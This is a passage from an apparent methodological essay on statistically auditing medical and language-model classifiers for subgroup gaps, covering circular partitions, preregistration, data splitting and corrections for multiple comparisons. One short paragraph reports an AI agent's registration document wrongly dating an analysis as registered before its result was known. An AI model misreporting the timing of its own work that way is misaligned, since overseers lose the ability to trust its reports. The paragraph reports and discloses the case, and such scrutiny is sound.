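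This is good evidence that the method can find a strong visual cause. But the experiment had no version in which the marks were unrelated to the disease during training, so it does not measure false alarms. Chang and colleagues did check for false alarms, using an artificial dataset in which every feature was equally important in all groups.

Next, Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a similar model trained on biomedical images and text. The gaps stayed about the same size, but the groups changed. Four of the 15 BiomedCLIP clusters were linked to lung disease, compared with none of the CLIP clusters. BiomedCLIP also produced a cluster of older patients, but none linked to body mass index (BMI), as one CLIP cluster had been. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that auditors should combine several such models to get more varied groups. The result also makes it harder to claim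 that any one set of clusters shows which kinds of patient the audited model serves badly.

### The pacemaker group

Bissoto and colleagues noticed many pacemakers in the images in A10, the cluster with the second-lowest accuracy. They suspected that the model was using pacemakers as a shortcut, so they retrained it with a method that minimises error in the worst-performing group, using membership of A10 as the group label. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on 200 images that other researchers had annotated for pacemakers.

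The gain is encouraging because the retraining used no pacemaker labels, but it is small. If half of the 200 patients had an enlarged heart, 3.2 points would correspond to about six images. The figures don't show that the original model performed worse on pacemaker patients than on others, since its balanced accuracy on the whole test set was also 70%. A10 ranks near the bottom for accuracy, but its balanced accuracy was above average, at about 76%, because the model caught 77% of the true cases there while raising more false alarms.

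### The worst cluster

Cluster A5 consists largely of X-rays that the model classified as positive. Its accuracy of 0.61 is the lowest in the study, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02. Bissoto and colleagues interpret this as a strong bias towards positive predictions and note that no recorded characteristic explains it. They do not discuss whether sorting X-rays by prediction could by itself have produced these numbers, but their published figures allow a rough check.

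In any group, accuracy depends on sensitivity, specificity and *prevalence*, the share of people who have the condition:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

In A5, prevalence is 61%, sensitivity is 0.98 and specificity is 0.02, so accuracy is 0.61 × 0.98 + 0.39 × 0.02, or about 0.61. The model calls nearly every case in A5 positive. If it called every case positive, sensitivity would be 1, specificity would be 0, and accuracy would equal prevalence, which would also be the share of positive calls that are correct.

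Comparing A5 with the model's other positive calls is therefore more useful than comparing it with all other images. Based on the figures for the whole test set, about 149 in every 1,000 patients have an enlarged heart. The model flags 70 of them and wrongly flags 51 of the other 851. So 70 of its 121 positive calls are correct, or 58%, though rounding in the published figures could move this by several points. In A5 the share is 61%, so the model's positive calls seem about as reliable there as across the whole test set.

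The BiomedCLIP clusters include one much like A5, with a sensitivity of 0.96, a specificity of 0.10 and an accuracy of 0.61. The embeddings were completely different but the model's predictions were the same, so the group probably comes from the predictions. An earlier study, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), found what may be another example in a skin cancer model. One cluster contained 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones, and the model's accuracy on it was 5%, so it must have called nearly all of the lesions malignant.

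Bissoto and colleagues point out that sensitivity, specificity and AUROC also differed between clusters, and that none of these depends on prevalence, but all three depend on how an auditor selects cases. Sorting by prediction pushes sensitivity towards 1 in one group and towards 0 in another. AUROC falls too, because cases with similar scores are harder to rank. If a model is perfectly calibrated (70% of patients who score 0.7 have the disease, and so on) and its scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its AUROC is 0.83 for all patients but 0.72 for those scoring above 0.5. The drop to 0.67 in A5 might have a similar cause.

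The direct check is to cluster the CLIP embeddings without the predictions, by setting γ to zero, and see whether a group like A5 appears. The 2025 study by Bissoto and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it would, because gaps widened as γ increased and the researchers chose the value just before the clusters became much less coherent, which was 10 for chest X-rays. Some of the other gaps might well remain. Sending A5 patients' X-rays to a specialist is still sensible when 39% of the calls are wrong, but a positive call alone indicates almost the same risk of error.

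### Clusters and the groups they are named after

Sorting by prediction also affects clusters in which the model makes few positive predictions. A5 contains many of the cases that the model correctly flagged, leaving fewer for the other clusters, and 11 of the 15 clusters have a sensitivity below the overall 0.47. One of them is A0, with a sensitivity of 0.10. Bissoto and colleagues associate A0 with men who have a high BMI, and suggest that doctors could assess such patients manually instead of relying on the model.

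The labelled data don't show this problem. Sensitivity was 0.48 for men and 0.47 for patients with a BMI above 40. The BiomedCLIP cluster associated with older patients had a sensitivity of 0.17, but sensitivity for all patients over 60 was 0.45. A cluster can contain unusually many older people and still leave out most older people, including those whose disease the model detected.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes this as a general weakness of automatic slice discovery. A model that does badly on the cases an algorithm has found often does no worse than usual on all the cases that fit the same description. The remedy is to treat the description as a hypothesis and test it by measuring performance on every case that fits.

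### When the outcome helps to define the group

A5 is an example of a *circular partition*, a division of cases that depends on the result the auditor then compares. The simplest version needs no clustering algorithm. If an auditor splits a population with no subgroups at the median of some normally distributed quantity, the averages of the two halves will be 0.8 standard deviations above and below the middle, a difference of 1.6. With enough people, this difference will be highly significant on any standard test, but it isn't evidence that there are two kinds of people.

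Testing on new data guards against chance patterns, but it will not expose this circularity, because cutting a fresh sample at the same point gives the same difference. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, showed a similar failure with 2,000 simulated datasets that contained no groups. They clustered some of the points, assigned the remaining points to those clusters, and tested for differences between the clusters using only the remaining points. The standard test still produced far too many false positives.

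Statisticians call it *double dipping* when someone uses the same data to choose a question and to answer it. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces warnings about the practice back to the 1940s. Clustering makes double dipping especially easy. *Post-clustering difference testing* (Hivert, Agniel and colleagues, 2022) developed tests to separate real differences between clusters from those the clustering creates.

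Gao and colleagues proposed a test that compares the distance between two clusters only with distances at which the algorithm would have found the same clusters. In one of their examples, the cluster centres are 4 units apart. If the two sets of points move closer together, the algorithm stops finding these clusters once the distance falls below 2.8. The test therefore excludes distances below 2.8, which makes 4 units look much smaller than it would on a scale that starts at zero.

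*Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to clusters of neural network embeddings. In simulations with no true clusters, the uncorrected test exceeded its intended 5% error rate in every setting, while the corrected test stayed within it. They also clustered gene activity in tumours from patients with low-risk neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. With two clusters, the corrected test found differences in 22 of 100 genes. With three or four clusters, it found far fewer, while the uncorrected test still found many.

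These tests can help an auditor who claims to have found distinct kinds of X-ray or patient. But they compare average measurements, not error rates, and the version by Mizui and colleagues requires a network that was not trained on the cases being tested.

For error rates, fresh data are enough if the model's output played no part in forming the groups. Clusters formed only from CLIP embeddings meet this condition, but clusters of the audited model's late-layer activations may not, even with γ at zero. The model computes its output from those activations, so examples with similar activations tend to get similar predictions. Groups formed by thresholding a latent that strongly influences the output may fail the condition for the same reason.

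Using an outside model such as CLIP avoids this without necessarily making the search less effective. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP embeddings recovered weak slices of natural images considerably better than the audited classifier's own activations did. The advantage was much smaller when the classifier relied on a shortcut, probably because its activations then represented the shortcut too.

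ICEMAN requires that a characteristic used to define subgroups predate the treatment. Similarly, subgroups in a model audit should be defined by something the audited model cannot affect. The CLIP embedding meets this requirement, as a characteristic recorded on admission would, but the model's prediction does not, just as length of stay did not in the intensive-care trial.

ICEMAN makes an exception for characteristics that treatment cannot change, such as sex or age, even when they are recorded later. Auditors can make the same exception. For example, patients' race labels are just as valid if a hospital collects them after the model has run.

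### Cut points on activation strength

An auditor who divides patients by a latent's activation strength has to choose a threshold. Zero is a natural choice for most latents, because they are inactive on most inputs. But a latent's name usually comes from the texts that activate it most strongly, and weaker activations may have little to do with that name. A high threshold gives a group that fits the name better but is smaller. To choose sensibly, the auditor should read examples from across the range of activations, not just the strongest.

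If someone tests every cutoff between the 10th and 90th percentiles and keeps the smallest p-value, the chance of getting a p-value below 0.05 when there is no real gap rises from 5% to roughly 40 or 50%. The tests overlap heavily, so the increase is smaller than it would be for the same number of independent tests.

Schandelmaier and colleagues describe an analysis with no cut point, from a kidney cancer trial in which the benefit of the drug interferon seemed to disappear as patients' white cell counts rose. The investigators plotted the drug's effect against the full range of counts, with uncertainty bands. An auditor can likewise plot the model's error rate against activation strength or, more simply, repeat the comparison at several thresholds. A steady rise in errors as activation increases is more convincing than a spike confined to one narrow range.

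### Small clusters

The clusters in the chest X-ray study ranged from 223 to 4,354 images, while the smallest labelled group had 711. Small groups give more extreme results by chance. The accuracies of fifteen random groups of 223 images would typically span about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 points for groups of about 1,500.

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many people in the cluster have the disease. Bissoto and colleagues note that clusters A4 and A14 differ by 24 percentage points in sensitivity, and they treat this as a sign of something the recorded attributes don't capture. But the estimate for A4 is 0.39 plus or minus 0.18, which implies only about 30 true cases. A direct comparison of the two clusters gives a p-value of roughly 0.01, which is weak evidence when 15 clusters make 105 possible pairs. The estimates are much more precise for the 6-point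 difference in accuracy between A1 and A13, two clusters of images taken from the side.

Auditors can guard against this by setting a minimum group size in advance and reporting the number of true cases alongside each sensitivity. Spotlight, the method that inspired DOMINO's mixture model, has a built-in minimum, which Eyuboglu and colleagues set at 2% of the data. In the chest X-ray test set, that minimum would be about 446 images, twice the size of the smallest cluster.

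### Differences in disease prevalence

Accuracy can also vary between groups simply because the disease is more common in some of them. Prevalence ranged from 8% to 61% across the X-ray clusters. Even if the model had the same sensitivity (0.47) and specificity (0.94) in every cluster, its accuracy would fall from 0.90 at the lowest prevalence to 0.65 at the highest. That difference covers most of the accuracy range that Bissoto and colleagues report. Across the labelled groups, prevalence ranged only from 10% to 24%, which would lower accuracy from 0.89 to 0.83.

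The usual check is to compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as Bissoto and colleagues did. This works only if the groups were not formed from the model's predictions, since sorting by prediction distorts both measures. With labelled groups, the check can change what a finding means. The model looks worse for Black patients on accuracy, at 0.83 against 0.87 overall. But its sensitivity was higher for Black patients (0.60 against 0.47 overall) and its specificity was lower (0.89 against 0.94). Compared with patients overall, it missed a smaller share of Black patients who had an enlarged heart and raised false alarms for a larger share of those who did not.

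## Stating the hypothesis in advance and testing it on fresh data

Under ICEMAN, a subgroup effect rates highest on prediction if the investigators stated its direction in an earlier protocol. Schandelmaier and colleagues give the example of a trial comparing two kinds of metal nail for broken shinbones. Surgeons insert one kind after reaming (widening) the canal inside the bone, which damages the bone's blood supply. The investigators predicted in their protocol that reamed nails would do relatively worse in open fractures, where this damage matters more, and the results matched their prediction.

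An auditor who finds a group by reading through latents cannot state the hypothesis in advance, because the finding comes first. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) uses the term HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known) for presenting such a finding as a prediction. The auditor can instead write the finding down as a fixed hypothesis and then test it on data not used in the search. The chelation researchers did much the same when they tested a subgroup result from TACT on new patients in TACT2.

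### What to write down

The latent that Ahsan and Wallace found is a good example because it gave them a specific suspicion. When they artificially strengthened it, the model classified more patients as at risk of becoming belligerent. This doesn't show that the model's ordinary answers differ between Black and White patients, but an auditor could test whether they do. The statement below, including its numbers, is invented.

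| Item | Frozen wording |
|---|---|
| Model and prompt | One named version of gemma-2-9b-it, with the full prompt and all settings attached |
| Group | Adults whose hospital record gives their race as Black, compared with those whose record says White |
| Outcome | False alarm rate: among patients with no recorded aggression during their stay, the share for whom the model answers "Yes" |
| Direction | Higher for Black patients |
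| Smallest gap that matters | 3 percentage points |
| Test | Difference between the two rates, with a 95% confidence interval. The hypothesis passes if the whole interval lies above 3 points. Refusals count as "No" |
| Data | One randomly chosen note from each of 800 Black and 4,000 White patients without recorded aggression, none of whom contributed to finding, naming or tuning the latent |
| Candidates examined | About 16,000 latents ranked, five read closely, three outcomes tried, one hypothesis frozen |

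The group definition does not refer to the latent, so another team could apply it without the same sparse autoencoder, and patients are not sorted by a quantity that influences the model's answer. The definition also separates race from mentions of cocaine and incarceration, which the latent responds to as well. A suspicion that those words matter more than race is a different hypothesis, and the auditor needs to state it separately. If no record contains the attribute, the auditor can use a written description instead. Peng and colleagues note that once researchers have used a latent to find a concept, they can label the data for that concept directly.

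Fixing the model and prompt in advance matters because small changes can reverse a result. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The versions differed in choices such as the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers, and the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction.

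In a large dataset, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the auditor also sets the smallest gap that matters. The rule in the table is strict. If the false alarm rate for White patients were 10%, the rate for Black patients would have to reach about 15.7% in the sample to pass, and the true gap would have to be about 7 points for the test to succeed 80% of the time. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for checking discoveries by AI research agents, uses the same kind of rule. A looser rule would require only a significant difference and an observed gap of at least 3 points. Either is defensible if the auditor chooses it beforehand. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of language model internals, the registered minimum for one accuracy gain was 8.25 points. The observed gain was 6.4 points, and the study reports it as unclear.

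The statement should also give the number of candidates, because a long search produces mostly bad leads. One test on fresh data has the same 5% false alarm rate however long the search was, but a larger share of bad leads means that more of the confirmed findings are false. Suppose that one lead in twenty is real and that the test detects 80% of the real ones. Of 1,000 leads, 40 real ones and about 48 false ones would pass at the 0.05 threshold, so more than half of the confirmed findings would be wrong.

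### Splitting the data

Fresh data can come from a new hospital or a later year, but usually an auditor has one dataset and divides it:

1. Randomly assign each patient, with all of that patient's records, to a search half or a test half.
2. Lock the test half away from everyone involved in the search.
3. Explore the search half without restriction.
4. Write the frozen statement and register it.
5. Run the stated test once on the test half, and report the result whatever it is.

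The gap usually shrinks when it is tested on fresh data, because the search favoured groups whose gaps happened to look large. Vaccaro cites a well-known psychology project that repeated published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large. An auditor should therefore not treat the gap in the search half as the true gap when calculating how many patients the test needs.

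Splitting the data by record instead of by patient invalidates the test. If one patient has 30 notes, an oddity in that patient's history will appear in both halves and look like a replicated finding. When training their race probe, Ahsan and Wallace avoided this by assigning patients, not notes, to the two sets and sampling one discharge summary per patient.

The test half also becomes less reliable each time it is reused. Suppose a hypothesis fails, and the auditor adjusts the group and tries again on the same patients. After ten unrelated attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* addresses this by giving auditors a fixed error budget and counting every audit they start against it, including those they never finish. In 2015 Dwork and colleagues proposed another partial remedy, the *reusable holdout*. The analyst sends each question to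 an algorithm, which answers from the search data unless the held-out data clearly disagree. In that case, it gives the held-out answer with random noise added. Each answer therefore reveals little about the held-out data, but the noise makes the method poorly suited to small groups.

Choosing the outcome measure after seeing the results has a similar effect to testing repeatedly, even if the auditor uses the test half only once. An auditor who can report a gap in accuracy, sensitivity, specificity or AUROC, in either direction, has several chances to find one.

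Splitting the data may leave too few members of a small group for a precise estimate. In the chest X-ray study by Bissoto and colleagues, halving the 30 or so true cases in cluster A4 would widen the margin of error on its sensitivity from 18 percentage points to about 25. An auditor worried about a rare group can, though, reserve more than half of its members for the test.

Splitting guards against flukes but does not cure a circular partition, such as one formed from the model's own predictions.

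### From latents to tested hypotheses

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, introduced HypotheSAEs, a method that applies most of this routine to latents. They used it to find features of texts that predict a target, such as which headlines attract more clicks. An auditor could use the same steps with a model's errors as the target instead.

The method first trains a sparse autoencoder with roughly a thousand latents on embeddings of the texts. A regression that penalises using many latents then selects the 20 that best predict the target. For each of these, GPT-4o compares texts that activate the latent strongly with texts that activate it weakly, and writes a description such as "asks a question directly to the reader". It does this three times, and the method keeps the description that best separates the two groups of texts.

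The latents then drop out. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, reads held-out texts and marks which ones fit each description, and a regression tests all 20 descriptions together. To count as significant, a description needs a p-value below 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by 20. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* gives these results for three real datasets:

| Dataset and target | Training | Validation | Held out | Significant, of 20 |
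|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of headlines: which gets more clicks | 8,800 | 1,000 | 4,400 | 15 |
| Restaurant reviews: star rating | 200,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 15 |
| Speeches in Congress: party | 114,000 | 16,000 | 12,000 | 15 |

Altogether, 45 of the 60 hypotheses were significant, compared with at most 24 for any of the three competing methods. Chance alone would produce about 0.15 significant results in 60 tests at this threshold. In a larger run on the speeches, only 33 of 100 hypotheses were significant, probably because candidates further down the list are weaker and overlap more with the others.

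Features could survive with small effects. Individually, the 15 surviving headline features predicted the winning headline with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58, so some were barely better than guessing. A feature also counted if its coefficient differed significantly from zero in either direction. An audit would need to add a predicted direction and a minimum gap size.

Movva and colleagues also worked out how much a finding can change on the way from latent to words. Let S be the gap in the average outcome between texts inside and outside a group. Then, for outcomes between 0 and 1,

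S(description) ≥ S(latent) − δ, where δ = (1 − overlap) / (share of texts outside the group)

The overlap is the share of texts activating the latent that fit the description, or the share of texts fitting the description that activate the latent, whichever is lower. If the two groups differ in size, the formula uses the larger one. With an overlap of 90% and a group containing 5% of the texts, δ is about 0.105. If the latent has an error gap of 15 points, the described group must then have a gap of at least 4.5 points. If the latent has a gap of 5 points, which is more typical of an audit, the formula does not guarantee any gap in the described group unless the overlap exceeds 95%. These are worst-case figures, and the described group may well show the full gap, but the auditor has to measure it.

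*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step by letting researchers name other variables to take into account when choosing latents. An auditor could use this to look for latents that predict errors beyond what note length already predicts.

### When there is too little data to split

Statisticians have developed two ways to search and test on the same cases. *Post-selection inference* adjusts the p-value for the search. In the test by Gao and colleagues, the p-value for two clusters is roughly

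p = P(distance between cluster averages ≥ observed distance | the algorithm finds these same two clusters)

Every case can help form the clusters and test them, but the assumptions are demanding. Measurements must be normally distributed around their true averages and independent across cases, and the analyst must know the variance. With a large sample, overestimating the variance does not add false alarms, but it makes real differences harder to detect. To make the calculation feasible, Gao and colleagues also hold more features of the data fixed than in the formula above, which can further reduce power.

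The calculation also depends on the clustering algorithm. Gao and colleagues derived theirs for hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. Chen and Witten (2023) extended it to k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*. For other algorithms, Gao and colleagues approximate it by simulation.

*Data thinning* splits each measurement rather than the patients. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this for several common distributions. The simplest case is a count, such as the number of times a patient visited the emergency department. The analyst tosses a coin for each visit to assign it to pile one or pile two. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for random events, the sizes of the two piles are statistically independent. The analyst can then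 form clusters using pile one and compare them using pile two. Every patient has a count in both piles, so the analyst doesn't have to assign new patients to clusters, the step that made ordinary splitting fail in the simulations by Gao and colleagues.

For a normally distributed measurement x with variance σ², the analyst draws the first part at random from a normal distribution with mean εx and variance ε(1 − ε)σ². The second part is x minus the first, and ε sets the share of information that goes into the first. This again requires knowing the variance. If the analyst uses a wrong value s² in place of σ², the covariance between the parts is ε(1 − ε)(σ² − s²) instead of zero. With an even split and a true variance four times the assumed one, the correlation between the parts is 0.6, so the test is no longer independent of the search.

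*On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that survey statisticians usually have reliable estimates of the variance. An auditor working with embeddings would need the variances and correlations of several hundred numbers. Latents are a worse fit because most of them are zero on most inputs, so their values are far from normally distributed. Thinning also fails for single yes-or-no results, such as whether the model was right about a patient.

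Both methods can therefore help to show that clusters are distinct, but neither solves the problem of testing an error rate in a small group. The auditor can often solve it more simply by forming groups from an outside model's embeddings and keeping the audited model's predictions and errors hidden until the groups are final. The errors are then fresh data, so the auditor can use all the patients both to form the groups and to test them, but still has to correct for the number of groups.

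### Registering the statement

A frozen statement of the hypothesis needs a date that the auditor cannot alter, which a public registry such as the Open Science Framework provides. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) acknowledges the weakness of freezing it privately. Its preregistration comes with a hash, a code computed from a file's contents, which changes if anyone edits the file. A reader can use the hash to check that a copy is unaltered, but the only record of when the preregistration was frozen is in a private repository.

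Dates matter because a registration document can mistakenly say that an analysis was registered before its result was known. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes studies that an AI agent designed and ran under a human author's direction. One analysis went into a registration document a day after the agent had computed the result, but the document said the registration came first. The paper discloses this and counts the analysis as unregistered.

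Registering a hypothesis is also of little use without fresh data. An auditor who has already run a model on a set of notes can register a result they have seen as a prediction, then confirm it on the same notes. In Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents, researchers therefore disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried and which models they used.

Some recent studies of model internals register their tests. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* labels each analysis according to whether the researchers fixed the rule before the run, wrote it down before seeing the result, or were exploring. For *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the researchers wrote down in advance what they would conclude from null and unfavourable results, and they report two such conclusions that they would have preferred to avoid. Plans can also change a good deal, and *When Model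 Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of evaluation methods, logs 147 amendments. Logging amendments is better than hiding them, but a reader would need a long time to check that none of these was made to suit the results.

Most proposals to make registration routine concern AI research and evaluation in general. *Reproducibility* (2025) suggests that publication venues should require it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists preregistration among the reforms psychology adopted, but its own recommendations for interpretability concentrate on measuring uncertainty and comparing findings with null models. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations.

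Very few AI evaluations seem to be preregistered. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format for AI evaluations that includes a field for preregistration. According to *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding pitch for a registration tool, that field was filled in for none of 635 benchmarks.

### Does registration slow down or hide safety findings?

Waiting for a registered test leaves patients at risk if the model is already missing disease in their group. Vaccaro also considers the objection that compulsory registration would discourage the unplanned exploration that led to some of the field's most important findings.

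The reply to both objections is that registration restricts what an auditor can claim but still lets them explore and publish. An auditor who finds a worrying latent can report it the same day as an unconfirmed lead. Vaccaro argues that this protects surprising findings, because a finding is more credible when researchers label it exploratory and later confirm it than when they present it as predicted all along. The delay can also be short, since confirming the lead may take only one more run of the model if the auditor set aside half the data for testing at the start.

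A harder problem is that a company could dismiss a lead as unconfirmed and never test it. Registration doesn't prevent this, and the company may even use the label "exploratory" as an excuse. Publishing the frozen statement helps somewhat, because an outside team with suitable data can then run the test itself, and anyone can see if the company never reports a result.

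## Testing the difference between groups and correcting for the number of comparisons

A hypothesis fixed before testing still needs a test that matches its claim. The equivalent in an audit of medicine's interaction test depends on whether the claim is that the model does worse on a group or that changing the model or its input affects that group more than others.

### Gaps and interactions

If the claim is that the model does worse on a group, the quantity to test is a *gap*. For error rates, the gap and its standard error are

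gap = p₁ − p₀

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ )

Here p₁ is the error rate among the n₁ people in the group, and p₀ is the rate among the n₀ people outside it. The *standard error* (SE) is roughly how far the gap in a sample tends to be from the true gap. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z, and a z of about 2 or −2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05. To compare sensitivity, the auditor uses the same formulas but counts only people who have the disease.

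An interaction in medicine's sense is a difference of differences. The auditor runs the model twice on each person, once unchanged and once after an intervention, such as swapping the race stated in a note or removing a latent. The auditor then compares how much the output changed in each group:

interaction = d₁ − d₀

SE = √( s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀ )

Here d₁ and d₀ are the average changes inside and outside the group, and s₁² and s₀² are the variances of the individual changes. Askari and Golnari measured a similar quantity when they erased demographic information from BiomedCLIP's embeddings, and found an interaction of 0.113 for patients under 40.

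### Significant in one group but not in the other

Suppose an auditor removes a latent and counts the model's errors on 1,800 White and 200 Black patients. Among the White patients, the removal corrects 90 errors and causes 36 new ones, so the error rate falls by 3 percentage points, with a p-value far below 0.001. Among the Black patients, it corrects 10 errors and causes 4 new ones. The error rate also falls by 3 points, but the p-value is 0.11.

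An auditor who tested each group separately might report that removing the latent helps White patients and not Black patients, even though the estimated effects are identical. The p-values differ only because one group is nine times as large. The estimated interaction, which is the difference between the two effects, is zero with a standard error of about 2 points. The data are therefore compatible with a true difference of nearly 4 points in either direction, so the auditor can't claim that the true effects are equal.

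Running both versions of the model on every patient makes this comparison much more precise. If the auditor had run only one version on each patient, the way most trials give each patient either the treatment or the control, the standard error would have been about 4.5 points, assuming error rates of about 10%.

### One gap among many

Suppose a latent flags 200 of 2,000 cases. The model makes 30 errors on the flagged cases and 180 on the other 1,800, so the error rates are 15% and 10%. If there were no real gap, both groups would share one error rate, best estimated as 210 out of 2,000, or 10.5%. The usual test substitutes this pooled rate for both p₁ and p₀ in the formula. The standard error is then 2.3 percentage points, z is about 2.2 and p is about 0.03.

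With the two separate rates, the standard error is 2.6 points, z is 1.9 and p is 0.06. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses separate rates for large groups, so this gap would not be significant under its test. An auditor should therefore specify the formula in the frozen statement. Even the smaller p-value would get only a second-column answer on ICEMAN.

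The result is weaker still if the auditor tested 100 groups. With no real gaps, about three would have p-values this small. If the groups were independent, the chance of at least one such p-value would be about 95%.

Testing 16,384 latents at the 0.05 threshold would give about 819 false positives by chance alone. Overlap between latents does not change that average, but it makes false positives cluster, because latents that activate on the same patients tend to produce them together. A dozen related latents pointing to the same group may therefore all reflect a single chance difference.

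### Three ways to correct

The simplest correction is *Bonferroni*, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 100 groups the threshold is 0.0005, and for 16,384 latents it is about 0.000003. In the example above, the model would have to make 42 errors on the 200 flagged cases, instead of 30, for the difference to pass the stricter threshold. Bonferroni keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, no matter how the groups overlap. *Holm's* version gives the same protection but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails.

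Both methods work well when the list of groups is short and each group needs its own verdict. They are stricter than necessary when groups overlap heavily. If 100 latents all flagged exactly the same patients, there would be only one distinct test, but Bonferroni would still require a p-value of 0.0005 or less.

Controlling the *false discovery rate* is less strict. It limits the average share of flagged groups that are false alarms, instead of the chance of having any. The standard method is the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies to audits. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

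k-th smallest p-value ≤ (k/m) × α

where α is the permitted share of false alarms. The auditor then flags the k groups with the smallest p-values. With 100 groups and α at 0.05, ten groups pass together if the tenth-smallest p-value is at most 0.005.

This procedure suits an auditor who wants a list of leads to follow up. It is a poor basis for a verdict on one group, because the 5% applies to the whole list and a particular entry may be much less reliable. Overlap between groups also matters more than it does for Bonferroni. The procedure works for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, but the proof in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* covers only groups with no members in common, which is rarely true of groups defined by latents.

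A *permutation test on the largest gap* takes overlap into account directly:

1. Keep every patient's group memberships as they are.
2. Shuffle the model's errors among the patients at random.
3. Calculate z for every group and record the largest.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times.

The largest z in the real data is significant if it exceeds 95% of the recorded values. Because the memberships stay fixed, a hundred identical latents count as one comparison. Robbani's shuffling of group labels worked the same way. The auditor should compare z values instead of raw gaps, because the smallest groups would nearly always produce the largest raw gap.

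Shuffling treats every patient as equally likely to have an error. If errors are more common in long notes, any latent that correlates with note length will look significant. The auditor can prevent this by shuffling only among notes of similar length.

All of these corrections have to count every comparison the auditor tried. Testing 16,384 latents on three outcomes, for example, means 49,152 tests. No correction makes the results valid if the partition is circular.

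### How many people a test needs

If the true error rate were 15% among 200 flagged cases and 10% among 1,800 others, a test at the 0.05 threshold would detect the gap about 58% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for 100 groups would reduce that to about 13%, and a correction for 16,384 latents would reduce it to under 2%.

The correction requires less extra data than those figures suggest. For 80% power, a single test of this gap needs about 360 flagged cases and nine times as many others. Correcting for 16,384 latents raises the number of flagged cases needed to about 1,330, which is less than four times as many. Adding people outside the group hardly helps, because the 200 flagged cases account for 93% of the uncertainty in the gap.

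Detecting an interaction takes far more data than detecting an overall effect. If N people have individual changes with variance s², their average change has variance s²/N. Splitting them into two equal groups gives each group's average a variance of 2s²/N, and the difference between the averages a variance of 4s²/N. The standard error is twice as large, and bringing it back down to the original level takes four times as many people. If the interaction is half as large as the overall effect, detecting it takes sixteen times as many. When one group makes up 10% of the sample, these multiples rise to about 11 and 44.

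*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) shows that statistical power can fall quickly as subgroups are defined by more characteristics, even in a large dataset. The study used about 50,000 test patients to compare two models that predict deaths in intensive care. It measured the difference in AUROC between the models within each of 158 overlapping subgroups chosen in advance. Of the 156 subgroups for which power could be calculated, 57 had enough patients for an adequately powered comparison, including 75% of the groups defined by one characteristic, 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three.

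To correct for the number of comparisons, he resampled the patients 2,000 times and used the Romano–Wolf method, which compares the largest result with the largest in each resample and then works down the list. No subgroup met his full criteria for high priority before or after the correction. With so little statistical power, this is weak evidence that the models agree across subgroups.

### Why the largest gaps shrink

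A gap that an auditor selects because it is large is usually an overestimate. Suppose the true gap is 2 points, with error rates of 12% and 10%, and the groups again contain 200 and 1,800 cases. Only sample gaps above about 4.4 points are significant, so every significant result in the right direction is more than twice the true gap. These results average about 5.7 points, nearly three times the true gap.

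Choosing the largest of many gaps has a similar effect. If an auditor examined 100 independent groups of this size, all with a true error rate of 10%, the largest gap would average about 5.6 points, which is more than the 5-point gap in the worked example.

Real audits show this exaggeration too. Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, searched half of each of several datasets for groups whose risk the model misjudged. The biases they found had the same direction in the other half but were smaller.

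Rankings can be even less stable. Adu Bonsu ranked subgroups on two different parts of his data, and the rankings barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.032. Noise may not be the only reason, because one ranking combined the AUROC difference with the subgroup's death rate while the other used the AUROC difference alone.

*Shrinkage* is the usual remedy. It pulls each observed gap towards the average gap, and pulls harder when the estimate is noisy:

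shrunken gap = average gap + w × (observed gap − average gap), where w = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

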